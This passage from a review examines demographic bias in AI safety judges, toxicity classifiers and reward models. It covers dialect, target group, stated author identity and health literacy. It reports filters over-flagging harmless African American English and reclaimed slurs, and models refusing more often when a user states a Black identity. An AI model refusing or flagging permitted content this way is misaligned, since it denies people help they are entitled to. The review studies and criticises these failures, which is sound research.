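| C | 20 from safe to unsafe | 20 from unsafe to safe | 1 | Both error rates fall by 10 points |

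All three judges have a flip rate of 10%. Judge A differs from the others in the direction of its changes, but B and C have the same odds ratio because the changes within each judge cancel out. Both show nonuniform DIF. To learn that stories make B worse and C better, the auditor needs human labels showing which answers are harmful, even with a matched-pair design.

Real judges sometimes behave like C. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, some additions made Claude Haiku 4.5 catch 10 harmful answers it had originally missed, and changed no verdicts from unsafe to safe. In an example from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, an answer predicted a woman's credit score without explanation or disclaimer. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the English version safe and the Hindi translation unsafe, and a human annotator agreed that the Hindi version was unsafe.

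## Experiments that change the dialect or the group named

A matched pair can also differ in a feature that conveys information about people, and a judge that changes its verdict within such a pair isn't always wrong. Studies that use these pairs often mix three cues: the dialect of the text, the identity its author states, and the group the text is about. Each cue needs its own test because one can change a judge's verdict when the others don't.

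| Cue | Example of a matched pair | When different verdicts could be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect of the text | One answer in standard English and in African American English | The rewrite changed the meaning |
| Stated identity of the author | One post with and without a note that the author is Black | The policy lets members of a group use words that outsiders may not |
| Group the text talks about | One insult aimed at women and at Muslims | The policy protects one group and not the other |

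A post in which a Black author uses a reclaimed slur may carry all three cues. If a judge flags it, the verdict alone doesn't show which cue caused the flag.

### The 2019 findings on African American English

The oldest evidence concerns toxicity classifiers and African American English (also called AAVE or AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Many African Americans use it, though not all of them and not all the time.

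In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two large sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The classifier trained on the first set marked 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in "white-aligned" English, the kind typical of white users. Its overall accuracy was still higher on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Crowdworkers had labelled 77% of all tweets in that set offensive, and the label was especially common for African American English, so there were few non-offensive tweets in the dialect and errors on them barely lowered accuracy.

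The second classifier wrongly called 26.0% of tweets in African American English abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets that crowdworkers had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, it wrongly passed 30.5% of the white-aligned ones as normal, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

These error rates treat the crowdworkers' labels as correct, but the labels contributed to the bias. Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". That share fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so some of the original labels probably reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect. But the lower figures aren't necessarily correct, because three quarters of the workers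 were white and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, then applied them to other tweets by people who mostly wrote in either African American English or white-aligned English. One classifier labelled 4.9% of the African American English tweets as hate speech and 17.3% as offensive, compared with 1.9% and 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets.

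Those are raw differences, or impact, and could partly reflect how often each group uses insults. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison among tweets that shared a keyword, a rough form of matching. Most gaps shrank under this control but didn't disappear. Among tweets with a common variant of the n-word, however, the hate-speech gap reversed, with the same classifier labeling 57.8% of the African American English tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech.

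The published figures also give a rough estimate of how much the keywords matter. The n-word variant appeared in 2.25% of the tweets in African American English and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. A second keyword, a sexist insult, appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. The classifier flagged nearly every tweet with either word, so the two words can explain about 3.3 points, or a quarter, of the 13.8-point gap in total flags. The rest comes from other differences between the tweets. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the study couldn't establish how much of the rest was bias.

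Davidson and colleagues suspected that the training data over-represented African American English, because researchers had collected tweets by searching for suspect words that are sometimes common in the dialect, and that annotators had then added their own prejudices. Using expert annotators didn't solve this. A classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racism activists still flagged African American English as sexist almost twice as often. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) later found that some topics in one of these datasets were both racialised and disproportionately labelled abusive. An audit that used such labels as its matching variable would build the annotators' bias into its definition of equal harm.

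### Reward models and language-model judges

Later studies moved from trained classifiers to language models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which predict the answers people would prefer and supply the scores used in training. It took 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, from RewardBench, a benchmark that covers helpfulness and safety, and used rules to convert the questions and answers into African American English. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the conversion, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, the model scored a refusal higher in standard English but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher in the dialect.

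The models also scored standard versions of the answers 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations higher than dialect versions. They preferred the standard versions even when the question was in African American English. That preference isn't clearly a fault, because users may not want a chatbot to imitate them. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of a fault, provided the conversion to dialect didn't change which answer was better.

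Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, tested three small language models as judges on 60 language varieties, including 11 of English. The judges rated the toxicity of statements from 1 to 5. The researchers then measured dialectal consistency as

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\text{Acc}_{\text{standard}} - \text{Acc}_{i}\right|$$

Here m is the number of dialects and Acc is the judge's rate of agreement with human labels. Two judges scored above 98% for consistency and the third scored 91.75%. A judge can score high even if its verdicts change with dialect, because the formula compares only its accuracy in each dialect. Suppose half of 100 statements are toxic, and a judge passes all of them in standard English and flags all of them in the dialect. It is 50% accurate both times, so its consistency is 100% even though every verdict changed.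 The judges agreed with human labels only about 49% of the time on average, so many errors could have cancelled out in this way.

Dialect bias may also depend on whether a model rates texts separately or side by side. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked models to rate tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and aggression. The tweets came in pairs with the same intent, one in African American English and one in standard English. The models rated the African American English tweets more negatively when they saw each tweet alone, and the gap grew when they saw both together. It grew further when the prompt named the dialects. Fine-tuning a model to give both versions the same score reduced the gap for several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement did not hold consistently in side-by-side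 ratings.

These ratings were of traits rather than safety, and some versions of the Llama model did not show the amplification consistently. The same effect could still appear in judges that choose the safer of two answers, because when two texts mean the same thing, dialect is almost the only basis for preferring one, much as the apology was in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's near-identical copies. An audit that scores answers one at a time could therefore underestimate the bias of a judge that will be used to compare them.

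### Separating dialect from unfamiliar text

A judge might react to a dialect only because the text looks unusual, in which case misspelled standard English should have the same effect. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested this explanation in *Not Safe for All*, using filters that screen requests to image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless requests in each of five English dialects, which gave 23,080 pairs of original and rewritten requests.

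For each pair, a program also made a version of the standard request with random typos. It adjusted the number of typos until the misspelled request was as far from the original as the dialect version was, according to CLIP, a model that represents the content of texts and images as vectors. The dialect-specific effect is then

$$\text{bias gap} = \Delta_{\text{dialect}} - \Delta_{\text{typo}}$$

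Each Δ is the change in flag rate from the standard version. The table gives Δ for the dialect version in percentage points, with Δ for the typo version in parentheses.

| Dialect | NSFW-T, harmless requests flagged | LatentGuard, harmful requests flagged | OpenAI Moderation, harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in standard English | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | +16.8 (0.0) | +15.1 (−3.6) | −3.1 (−1.2) |
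| Chicano | +28.2 (−0.1) | +7.9 (−2.6) | −1.9 (−0.3) |
| Colloquial Singaporean | +5.7 (+0.4) | +4.7 (−2.6) | −1.5 (−0.4) |
| Indian | +0.1 (+0.1) | −2.7 (−1.8) | −0.2 (−0.3) |
| Jamaican | −7.5 (−0.1) | +4.4 (−1.4) | −4.6 (−2.8) |

Adding typos to harmless requests hardly changed how often NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier, flagged them, so unusual text in general can't explain its false alarms on Chicano and African American English. By contrast, the detection rate of OpenAI's filter fell by 4.6 points on Jamaican English, but typos alone account for 2.8 of those points, leaving only 1.8 specific to the dialect.

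The filters also fail in different ways. LatentGuard flagged more harmful requests when they were in dialect, which Kim and colleagues describe as over-flagging, though it means the filter missed less harm. In African American English, NSFW-T's odds of flagging rose about 2.6-fold for harmless requests and 2.9-fold for harmful ones, which is close to uniform DIF. In Chicano English they rose 4.2-fold for harmless requests but only 1.3-fold for harmful ones, so the DIF is nonuniform and the filter became much worse at telling the two apart. In Jamaican English the filter did better than in standard English, raising fewer false alarms and catching slightly more harm.

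The typo control moves the text as far as the dialect rewrites do, as measured by CLIP, but typos break words into fragments, while a dialect replaces them with other words. CLIP's measure of distance may also differ from what each filter responds to. The control therefore makes it unlikely that NSFW-T was reacting to unusual text in general, but it can't identify which features of the rewrites caused the false alarms.

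One plausible cause is a lack of dialect in the training data. The researchers retrained the type of model behind NSFW-T on standard English alone, and its false-alarm rates in the dialects differed from its rate in standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When dialect text made up 1% of the training data, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. But the training and test texts came from the same rewriting process, so the model may have learned GPT-5.4's version of the dialects rather than the way people write them.

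### Are machine rewrites faithful to real speakers?

Most of these experiments depend on automatic rewrites. The best direct check comes from Mire and colleagues, who also scored 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets in African American English with human translations into standard English. All 17 reward models favored standard English on the machine rewrites. On the human-written pairs, six favored standard English, nine favored African American English, and two showed no significant difference.

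The human pairs are also mostly social media posts rather than chatbot answers, and they came without a question, so the researchers gave the models an empty prompt. The direction of translation may matter too, because standard English was the original in the machine set, while the dialect was the original in most of the human set. A model that preferred original text to translations, regardless of dialect, would appear biased against the dialect in the machine set and might appear biased towards it in the human set. The strong preference for standard English in the machine set is therefore weak evidence about how these models would treat real speakers.

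Speakers of African American English have checked some of the rewriting tools. Three speakers judged sentences produced by the ten grammar rules that Mire and colleagues used, and found each rule at least 91.4% accurate. That is good for one change, but a long answer may contain many. If each change had an 8.6% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, an answer with ten changes would have a 59% chance of at least one error. For a second set of rules, which imitates pronunciation through spelling, linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated the rewrites 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

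To check their requests without native speakers, Kim and colleagues had a second model translate every rewrite back into standard English and used automated scorers to compare the result with the original. One scorer found the same content in 98.5% of pairs, and another gave both versions the same harm rating in 94.9%. These results suggest that the meaning survived. But a caricature of a dialect can also translate back perfectly, so the test provides little evidence about whether anyone would write that way.

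Rewrites can also add slang that isn't part of the dialect's grammar. In one example from *Not Safe for All*, "exhausted" became "tired as hell". In another, a dynamic skateboard jump became "a sick jump trick and stuff", and NSFW-T's toxicity score for the whole request rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The filter might have reacted to the grammar, to the word "sick" or to something else. A speaker of African American English could have written the same request without "sick".

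Using real speech can also introduce errors. Faisal and colleagues asked a speaker from Dhaka to say Bengali sentences in his or her own words, then transcribed the recordings with speech recognition. Any transcription errors would have become part of the "dialect". A more convincing audit would have speakers write the dialect versions and other speakers rate both the original and dialect versions for harm and naturalness. Without that step, a gap in the judge's results shows how it treats a particular rewriting tool's output, which may differ from how it treats people.

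### The same sentence about seven groups

Changing the group named in a text is easier, because the experimenter can replace one term and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) did this with HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases for hate-speech detection. They used the 421 sentence templates that exist for all seven of its groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The benchmark labels 325 of these templates hateful and 96 non-hateful.

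Four models from Chinese companies classified the sentences. On the whole benchmark, their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful cases, was between 0.953 and 0.966. To see what those averages concealed, the researchers calculated an excess error for each group:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\right)$$

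T is the set of templates, and e is 1 if the model misclassifies template t for a given group and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average error for the other six groups on the same template. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it concerns women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women. If the model also misses the version about Muslims, the template adds 5/6. If it misses all seven versions, the template adds nothing. The researchers calculated the measure separately for hateful templates, where errors are missed harm, and non-hateful templates, where errors are false alarms.

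| Model | Excess missed harm about women, in points (95% interval) | With HateCheck's definition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 1.5 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | Not given |

Hy4's figure is equivalent to missing 27 more of the 325 hateful statements when they concern women. Hy4 missed sentences as plain as "Women are just so sickening" but flagged the same words about every other group. Random changes between runs would affect all groups about equally, so they probably don't explain the gap. Researchers first reported this kind of gap in 2021, in older classifiers.

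A model's seven excess errors always add up to zero, so a large excess for one group lowers the others. Hy4 also had an excess of 2.9 points for immigrants, but that figure compares immigrants with a set of groups that includes women. When both groups are compared with the other five, the gaps are about 9.0 points for women and 4.4 for immigrants. Because excess error is relative, it also can't detect a judge that misses hate against all seven groups equally, which is the anchor problem with groups in place of rubric criteria.

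#### What the models gave as reasons

Each model also wrote a short reason for its verdict. Hy4 dismissed "I really can't stand women like you" as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender", but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech against a group. Wang and Song used automatic text patterns to count the templates with such a contrast. A template counted if the model wrote that no group was the target or treated the matter as personal in the missed case, but mentioned protected status for at least one version it classified correctly. The contrast appeared in 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates about women, 9 of DeepSeek's 16 and 4 of GLM's 6.

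The contrast shows what rules the models state, but it is weaker evidence of what caused their verdicts. A model justifying a "non-hateful" verdict will naturally deny that the sentence attacks a group, and one justifying "hateful" will mention the group. Hy4 used similar denials in 60% of the cases about immigrants that it missed. The models also didn't follow the stated rule consistently. All four misclassified the same 26 cases, nearly all of them abuse of individuals or unprotected targets that they called hateful, such as "She should be killed." Yet DeepSeek excused a threat to murder "that woman" on the grounds that it was aimed at an individual.

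For some templates, giving both groups the same label is debatable. People often use "that woman" simply to identify someone, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to a minority status, so a reader could see more evidence of group hatred in the second phrase, even though HateCheck labels both sentences the same way. The experiment assumes that this difference explains none of the gap, but it may explain part of it. The argument doesn't apply to general statements about women.

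#### Adding a definition

The researchers then added to the prompt HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics. The gaps for women remained, and the changes were not statistically significant, but the definition may still have had an effect. DeepSeek's gap fell by 1.8 points, with an interval from a fall of 4.1 to a rise of 0.5, so the data are compatible with a large improvement or none.

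The definition had a clearer effect on immigrants, whom it doesn't mention. Hy4's excess missed harm for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. With the definition, Hy4 passed 13 statements it had previously caught, on the grounds that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition". Hy4 was arguably following its instructions, so the fault lay in a mismatch between the definition and the benchmark's labels. Even so, a policy that a developer adds to make a judge more consistent can remove protection from a group its author forgot to list.

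### Why the false-alarm gaps shrank

Before the statements were matched across groups, GLM appeared much too strict about text that mentions Black people. It wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about them, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the 96 non-hateful templates shared by all seven groups, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

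The groups had different test sentences. HateCheck includes 81 templates with reclaimed slurs, which exist only for some groups and accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people. The raw false-alarm rates therefore partly reflect which groups had these harder sentences. When the sentences were the same, naming a particular group rarely caused a false alarm. The gaps in missed harm remained under the same control because they arose on sentences that the groups shared.

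False alarms still do harm when a matched test has identified their cause. Matched tests also have to leave out reclaimed slurs, because not every group has one, and filters often silence people by flagging these words. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites the original HateCheck results, in which four systems classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs correctly but handled harmless profanity almost perfectly. An audit therefore needs both a matched comparison, to test the effect of the group's name, and a separate error rate for language that only some groups use.

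### The stated identity of the author

A judge may also need to know who wrote a text when it contains a reclaimed slur. Davidson and colleagues note that African Americans typically use one variant of the n-word innocuously, and ask what a moderator should do when a white user directs it at a Black user. If a policy treats the two cases differently, a judge that ignored the author's identity would misapply it. For most other content, such as a cooking question or a news summary, the author's race should make no difference.

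There is little direct evidence about how safety judges use information about dialect or social group. *Inside the Unfair Judge* tested seven judges on seven cues, including stated identity. For that cue, the researchers left each answer unchanged and appended a note attributing it to a member of a well-regarded or badly regarded social group. Across all seven cues, the negative versions brought large penalties, while the positive versions had a narrower range of effects.

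Those results don't transfer easily to race, gender or religion. One of the negative notes attributes the answer to "an extremist", which describes someone's views and could be relevant to safety. The judges also scored the quality of answers to benchmark questions rather than their safety. The label-swapping experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues did use ethnicity, but it also measured quality. A useful safety test would attach ordinary demographic labels to a fixed set of harmful and harmless answers and report how both error rates change.

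### When the answers themselves differ

A stated identity or a dialect can also change what the tested model writes, before any judge is involved. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open models the same tasks in two forms. In one, the user wrote in standard English and stated an identity, such as Black or Singaporean. In the other, the user wrote in African American or Singaporean English without stating an identity. Across more than 24,000 responses, stating a Black identity made refusals more common, while writing in dialect made them less common. Dialect users also received less sanitised answers on sensitive topics.

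Dialect and stated race therefore had opposite effects, so using dialect as a stand-in for stated race would have led to the wrong conclusion. However, the results may depend on the particular sentences used, because each dialect appeared in only one instruction. The researchers wrote these instructions with help from a language model and checked them against linguistic descriptions.

If a judge scored these responses, its safety rates for the groups would probably differ even if it were perfectly fair. To separate the two sources, an auditor can show the judge each answer with both versions of the question. Suppose the judge marks the following shares of answers safe:

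| | Judge sees the standard question | Judge sees the dialect question |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the model gave to the standard question | 80% | 74% |
| Answers the model gave to the dialect question | 70% | 64% |

An ordinary evaluation would compare only the 80% and the 64%. Of that 16-point gap, 10 points come from the answers, because they appear whichever question the judge is given. The other 6 come from the question's dialect, because they appear when the answer is the same. If the two questions mean the same thing, those 6 points are the judge's bias. The 10 points may be a real difference in safety, but the style of the answers could also be affecting the judge's ratings, and only human labels can distinguish the two.

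## Health questions and signs of low health literacy

A question's dialect should rarely change how strictly a judge evaluates the answer. Signs that the person asking struggles with medical information are harder to interpret, because an answer that is safe for one reader can be dangerous for another.

Health literacy is a person's ability to find, understand and use the health information and services they need to make good decisions. It overlaps with schooling but is not the same. In *Interview Administration of PROMIS Depression and Anxiety Short Forms*, Taple, Griffith and Wolf (2019) measured it with a test in which people follow directions for taking medicine and answer questions about documents such as consent forms. A score below 75 out of 100 counts as limited. Of the participants with limited health literacy, 63% had no education beyond high school, compared with 14% of the rest,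 so more than a third of the limited group had studied further.

### Vocabulary, vagueness, register and stated education

A chatbot or a judge doesn't have a user's health literacy test score, so researchers put signs of low health literacy into the text. The simplest sign is vocabulary. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) rewrote "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" as "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?"

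Another sign is vagueness. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had a language model rewrite mental-health questions as people with different levels of education might write them, with more or less detail. "What are some healthy ways for me to manage my eating disorder?" became "How can I control my food intake?" The new version is vaguer, but it is also a different question, because it no longer mentions a disorder and someone with anorexia could be asking for help to eat less.

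Researchers can also state the patient's education directly. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) did this and found that models wrote more complex explanations for more educated patients, but the explanations were often harder to read than public-health guidance recommends.

Register, or how formal the language is, often changes with vocabulary. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of medical answers in English and Chinese, varies the two separately. Its formal, high-literacy question uses the term "9-valent human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine", and its colloquial, low-literacy question uses "9-type HPV shot". Two other versions combine formal language with low literacy and colloquial language with high literacy.

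### When a different verdict is correct

Suppose someone asks how much acetaminophen (paracetamol) an adult can take, and the correct limit is 4 grams a day from all products. A technical answer gives the limit as "4 g per 24 hours, including combination products". A plain answer gives it as eight 500 mg tablets a day and warns that many cold medicines contain the same drug. A thin answer only advises against taking too much.

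A judge could correctly pass the technical answer for a pharmacist and flag it for someone who seems unlikely to understand it. The plain answer is safe for both users, and the judge should flag the thin answer for either of them because it leaves out the limit. If a judge passes the thin answer only when the question is in simple language, it applies a lower standard to answers for people with low health literacy.

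A judge can also make the opposite mistake by treating plain language as a sign of poor content. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that medical judges often confuse surface features with substance.

Whether a judge should treat the two readers differently depends on the policy. If the policy covers only the accuracy and completeness of the content, the verdict should be the same for both. If it also requires that the user can understand the answer, the verdicts may correctly differ in some cases.

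### DIF by health literacy in a depression questionnaire

Health researchers have already tested questionnaires for DIF by health literacy. Taple and colleagues studied two short questionnaires from PROMIS, a set of standard health measures developed by the US National Institutes of Health. They used data on 900 adults aged 55 to 74 in Chicago. Of the 888 who had completed the literacy test, 284 had limited health literacy and 604 had adequate health literacy. Interviewers read out eight statements about depression and seven about anxiety, and participants rated how often each had applied to them in the past week, from "never" to "always".

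The researchers used the lordif algorithm, which matches people on an estimated trait. They measured effect size with a pseudo-R², which shows how much better the model predicts people's answers when it includes their literacy group. They simulated 500 sets of data without DIF to see how large this value gets by chance, and set the cut-off at 0.002. Six of the 15 statements exceeded it.

| Statement | Slope, limited literacy | Slope, adequate literacy | Effect size | DIF type reported |
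|---|---|---|---|---|
| I felt worthless | 3.06 | 3.60 | 0.018 | Uniform |
| I felt hopeless | 4.93 | 5.61 | 0.007 | Uniform |
| I felt depressed | 2.88 | 4.22 | 0.006 | Nonuniform |
| I felt anxious | 1.91 | 3.15 | 0.004 | Uniform |
| I felt nervous | 3.52 | 3.92 | 0.004 | Uniform |
| I found it hard to focus on anything other than my anxiety | 1.95 | 2.78 | 0.004 | Nonuniform |

The slope, which is the discrimination value in the graded response model, was lower in the limited-literacy group for all six statements, so that group's answers were weaker evidence of depression or anxiety. For "I felt depressed", being one standard deviation more depressed multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 68 in the adequate-literacy group and about 18 in the limited-literacy group. Taple and colleagues suggest that the word "depressed" may be uncommon in everyday speech, carry stigma, or mean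 different things to different people.

The labels in the last column don't fit the slopes well. "I felt anxious" has the largest proportional difference in slope, yet its DIF is labeled uniform. This can happen because the algorithm bases the labels on logistic regressions rather than on these slopes.

Despite the DIF, the two groups had nearly identical expected total scores at the same level of depression or anxiety. The largest effect size was 0.018, and the researchers cite a guideline that treats anything below 0.13 as negligible. The effect might have been larger if participants had read the statements themselves, since an interviewer reading them aloud can check that someone has understood.

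Health literacy may not have caused the differential item functioning (DIF). Black participants made up 76% of the limited-literacy group and 30% of the other group, and the algorithm could compare only one pair of groups at a time. An audit that tested a judge on questions from real patients would have the same difficulty separating literacy from race and education.

### Plainer questions and thinner answers

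MIRA provides the best evidence that models themselves give worse answers to people who seem to have low health literacy. Xu and colleagues varied the language, register, literacy cue, opening and framing of 60 low-risk medical questions to produce 4,320 prompts. Two medically trained researchers approved the reworded questions. Five models answered every prompt, and GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

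The main score measured whether an answer left out information the user needed to judge the situation, such as a threshold, a timeline or a next step. Simple wording alone didn't count against an answer. The table shows the average change in each score, where a positive number is worse.

| Score | Low instead of high literacy cue | Colloquial instead of formal register |
|---|---|---|
| Information lost through simplification | +0.117 | −0.003 |
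| Completeness | +0.099 | −0.015 |
| Practical guidance | +0.078 | −0.039 |

The models almost never refused or avoided a question, and the researchers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. Answers to the low-literacy versions contained slightly less information. Register had little effect, but this was a weak test because some of the formal and colloquial questions were almost the same. In the high-literacy questions about one anxiety questionnaire, the formal version uses the phrase "self-assessment domains" and the colloquial version uses "self-assessment dimensions".

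Individual pairs often changed by more than the average, in both directions. GPT-5.4's answer scored at least one point worse on information loss with the low-literacy wording in 563 of 2,160 matched pairs, or 26%. The paper reports an average change of only 0.158 points for that model, so other pairs must have improved by about 275 points in total. If each improved by one point, that would be about 13% of pairs. Some changes in both directions would probably occur even if the model answered the same question twice.

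Some omissions matter more than others. In one pair of answers about caffeine in pregnancy, the low-literacy answer left out the fetal enzyme that explains why caffeine clears slowly, a detail many readers wouldn't need. In another pair, about choosing foods with a low glycemic index, it left out the cut-off of 55, which a reader would need to choose those foods.

These results also depend on the judge. On the 230 answers that people also scored, GPT-5.4-mini scored information loss about 0.16 points more leniently than people did on average, a gap larger than the literacy effect. This leniency cancels out if it was the same for both wordings, but a difference of 0.12 points between them could account for the whole effect. The researchers compared the judge's agreement with people across model families but not across literacy cues.

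Yun and colleagues found no comparable effect of plain language, but they measured something else. They gave eight models clinical trial abstracts and asked about each treatment in both positive and negative terms, such as whether it works or doesn't work. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each answer presented the evidence as for or against the treatment.

| Wording | Same conclusion, positive question asked twice | Same conclusion, positive and negative questions |
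|---|---|---|
| Technical | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| Plain | 75.5% | 71.9% |

Negative framing lowered agreement by about four percentage points in both rows. Plain language didn't significantly change the framing effect and, given the published standard error, is unlikely to have strengthened it by more than about 0.06 logits.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can reach the same conclusion for both readers and still give one of them fewer details. Yun and colleagues also supplied the same abstracts each time, whereas a chatbot that searches for its own sources might find worse ones for a vague question. Their judge may also have affected the comparison, because they worded its instructions slightly differently for plain and technical questions.

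### Two judges with opposite findings

Liu and colleagues directly tested how much the choice of judge matters. Three small medical or general models wrote 29,256 answers to simulated mental-health patients. The researchers varied the patients' race, gender and writing style, and removed answers that were too similar. Four models then produced 684,000 evaluations. Three, versions of Llama, Olmo and Qwen, worked as ordinary judges, while the fourth ran a system of several agents that checked each other's work.

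The three ordinary judges labelled whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinic, or get a resource such as a test or specialist referral. The table gives their raw agreement, followed in parentheses by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as Krippendorff's alpha does.

| Judges | Manage at home | Visit a clinic | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
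| Llama and Olmo | 31.1% (0.000) | 30.0% (0.016) | 97.6% (0.000) |
| Llama and Qwen | 24.7% (0.000) | 16.4% (0.008) | 96.2% (0.000) |
| Olmo and Qwen | 79.0% (0.480) | 72.5% (0.179) | 96.2% (0.375) |

The average kappa is low, at 0.118, mostly because Llama found advice to manage at home and to visit a clinic in nearly every answer. Olmo and Qwen alone average about 0.34, which is still low.

Olmo and Qwen also gave opposite results on writing style. Both judged the Llama model's answers to detailed and vague questions written in an eighth-grade style. The vague questions got more advice to visit a clinic than the detailed ones according to Olmo, but less according to Qwen. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher using only one judge could have published either result, depending on the judge.

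Both judges scored the same answers, so the disagreement must come from the judges, but it doesn't prove that either was biased against a style. Suppose half of the answers to vague questions urge a visit and the other half don't mention one, while every answer to a detailed question mentions a visit in passing. A strict judge would count 50% of the answers to vague questions and 0% of the answers to detailed ones, while a lenient judge would count 50% and 100%. The gap would reverse only because the judges differ on whether a passing mention counts. Human labels could show whether that happened here, but the study had none.

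In the paper's detailed results, race and gender made no significant difference to the treatment labels, but its abstract mentions significant differences by race and gender for some combinations of answering model and judge. The judges were small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so stronger ones may agree more. The researchers recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree, which would have exposed the problem in this case.

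### Gaps in the validation of medical judges

Most validation studies check whether a medical judge agrees with clinicians overall. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* covered 49 studies, of which 36 did no bias testing and only one examined bias by race, gender or socioeconomic status.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) validated VERA-MH, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Language models played ten fictional users in 90 conversations with three chatbots, and three clinicians rated each conversation. The clinicians agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.77, and GPT-4o, the main judge, agreed with their consensus at 0.81. But the study's four judges missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that clinicians had marked as high potential for harm.

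The fictional users varied in age, gender and race, but the main results don't include the judge's accuracy for any of these groups or by health literacy. Ten profiles would be too few to measure these differences reliably. The researchers did split the results by chatbot, suicide risk, realism, and how openly the user disclosed suicidal thoughts. Agreement between the judge and clinicians was higher when users were very open than when they disclosed less. These subgroups were small, but the pattern is relevant to health literacy because people who lack the words for their symptoms may also describe them vaguely.

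VERA-MH also combines its criteria differently from a questionnaire such as PROMIS, where a small bias in one statement has little effect on the total because the other statements dilute it. In each of its five areas of safety, VERA-MH bases the rating on the most serious problem, so an error on a single criterion can turn the best rating into the worst.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedQADE, a set of 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards. Ten physicians and nine language-model judges marked five models' answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they weren't sure. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians almost as closely as a typical physician agreed with the others (a kappa of 0.694 compared with 0.709).

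The judges, however, abstained much less often than the physicians. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The study compared judges by question difficulty and tested whether they favoured their own answers, but it couldn't compare user groups because the questions came from flashcards rather than patients. The results therefore don't show whether a judge would abstain when a patient's vague question gave it too little information.

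Even high accuracy may be poor evidence that a judge can assess harm. In *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges*, Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues (2025) compared five open models' judgments of patient-facing answers with clinicians' labels. Accuracy on the extent of possible harm ranged from 41% to 91%. The two judges that reached 91% also had identical accuracy on all seven other criteria. That could happen if both nearly always chose the most common label, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels were highly skewed. They also didn't report results by user group.

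### How to test a judge directly

No published study appears to test a safety judge for DIF by health literacy. Such a study would pair each answer with a technical and a plain version of the same question, then compare the judge's verdicts where the two pairs are equally harmful to the person asking.

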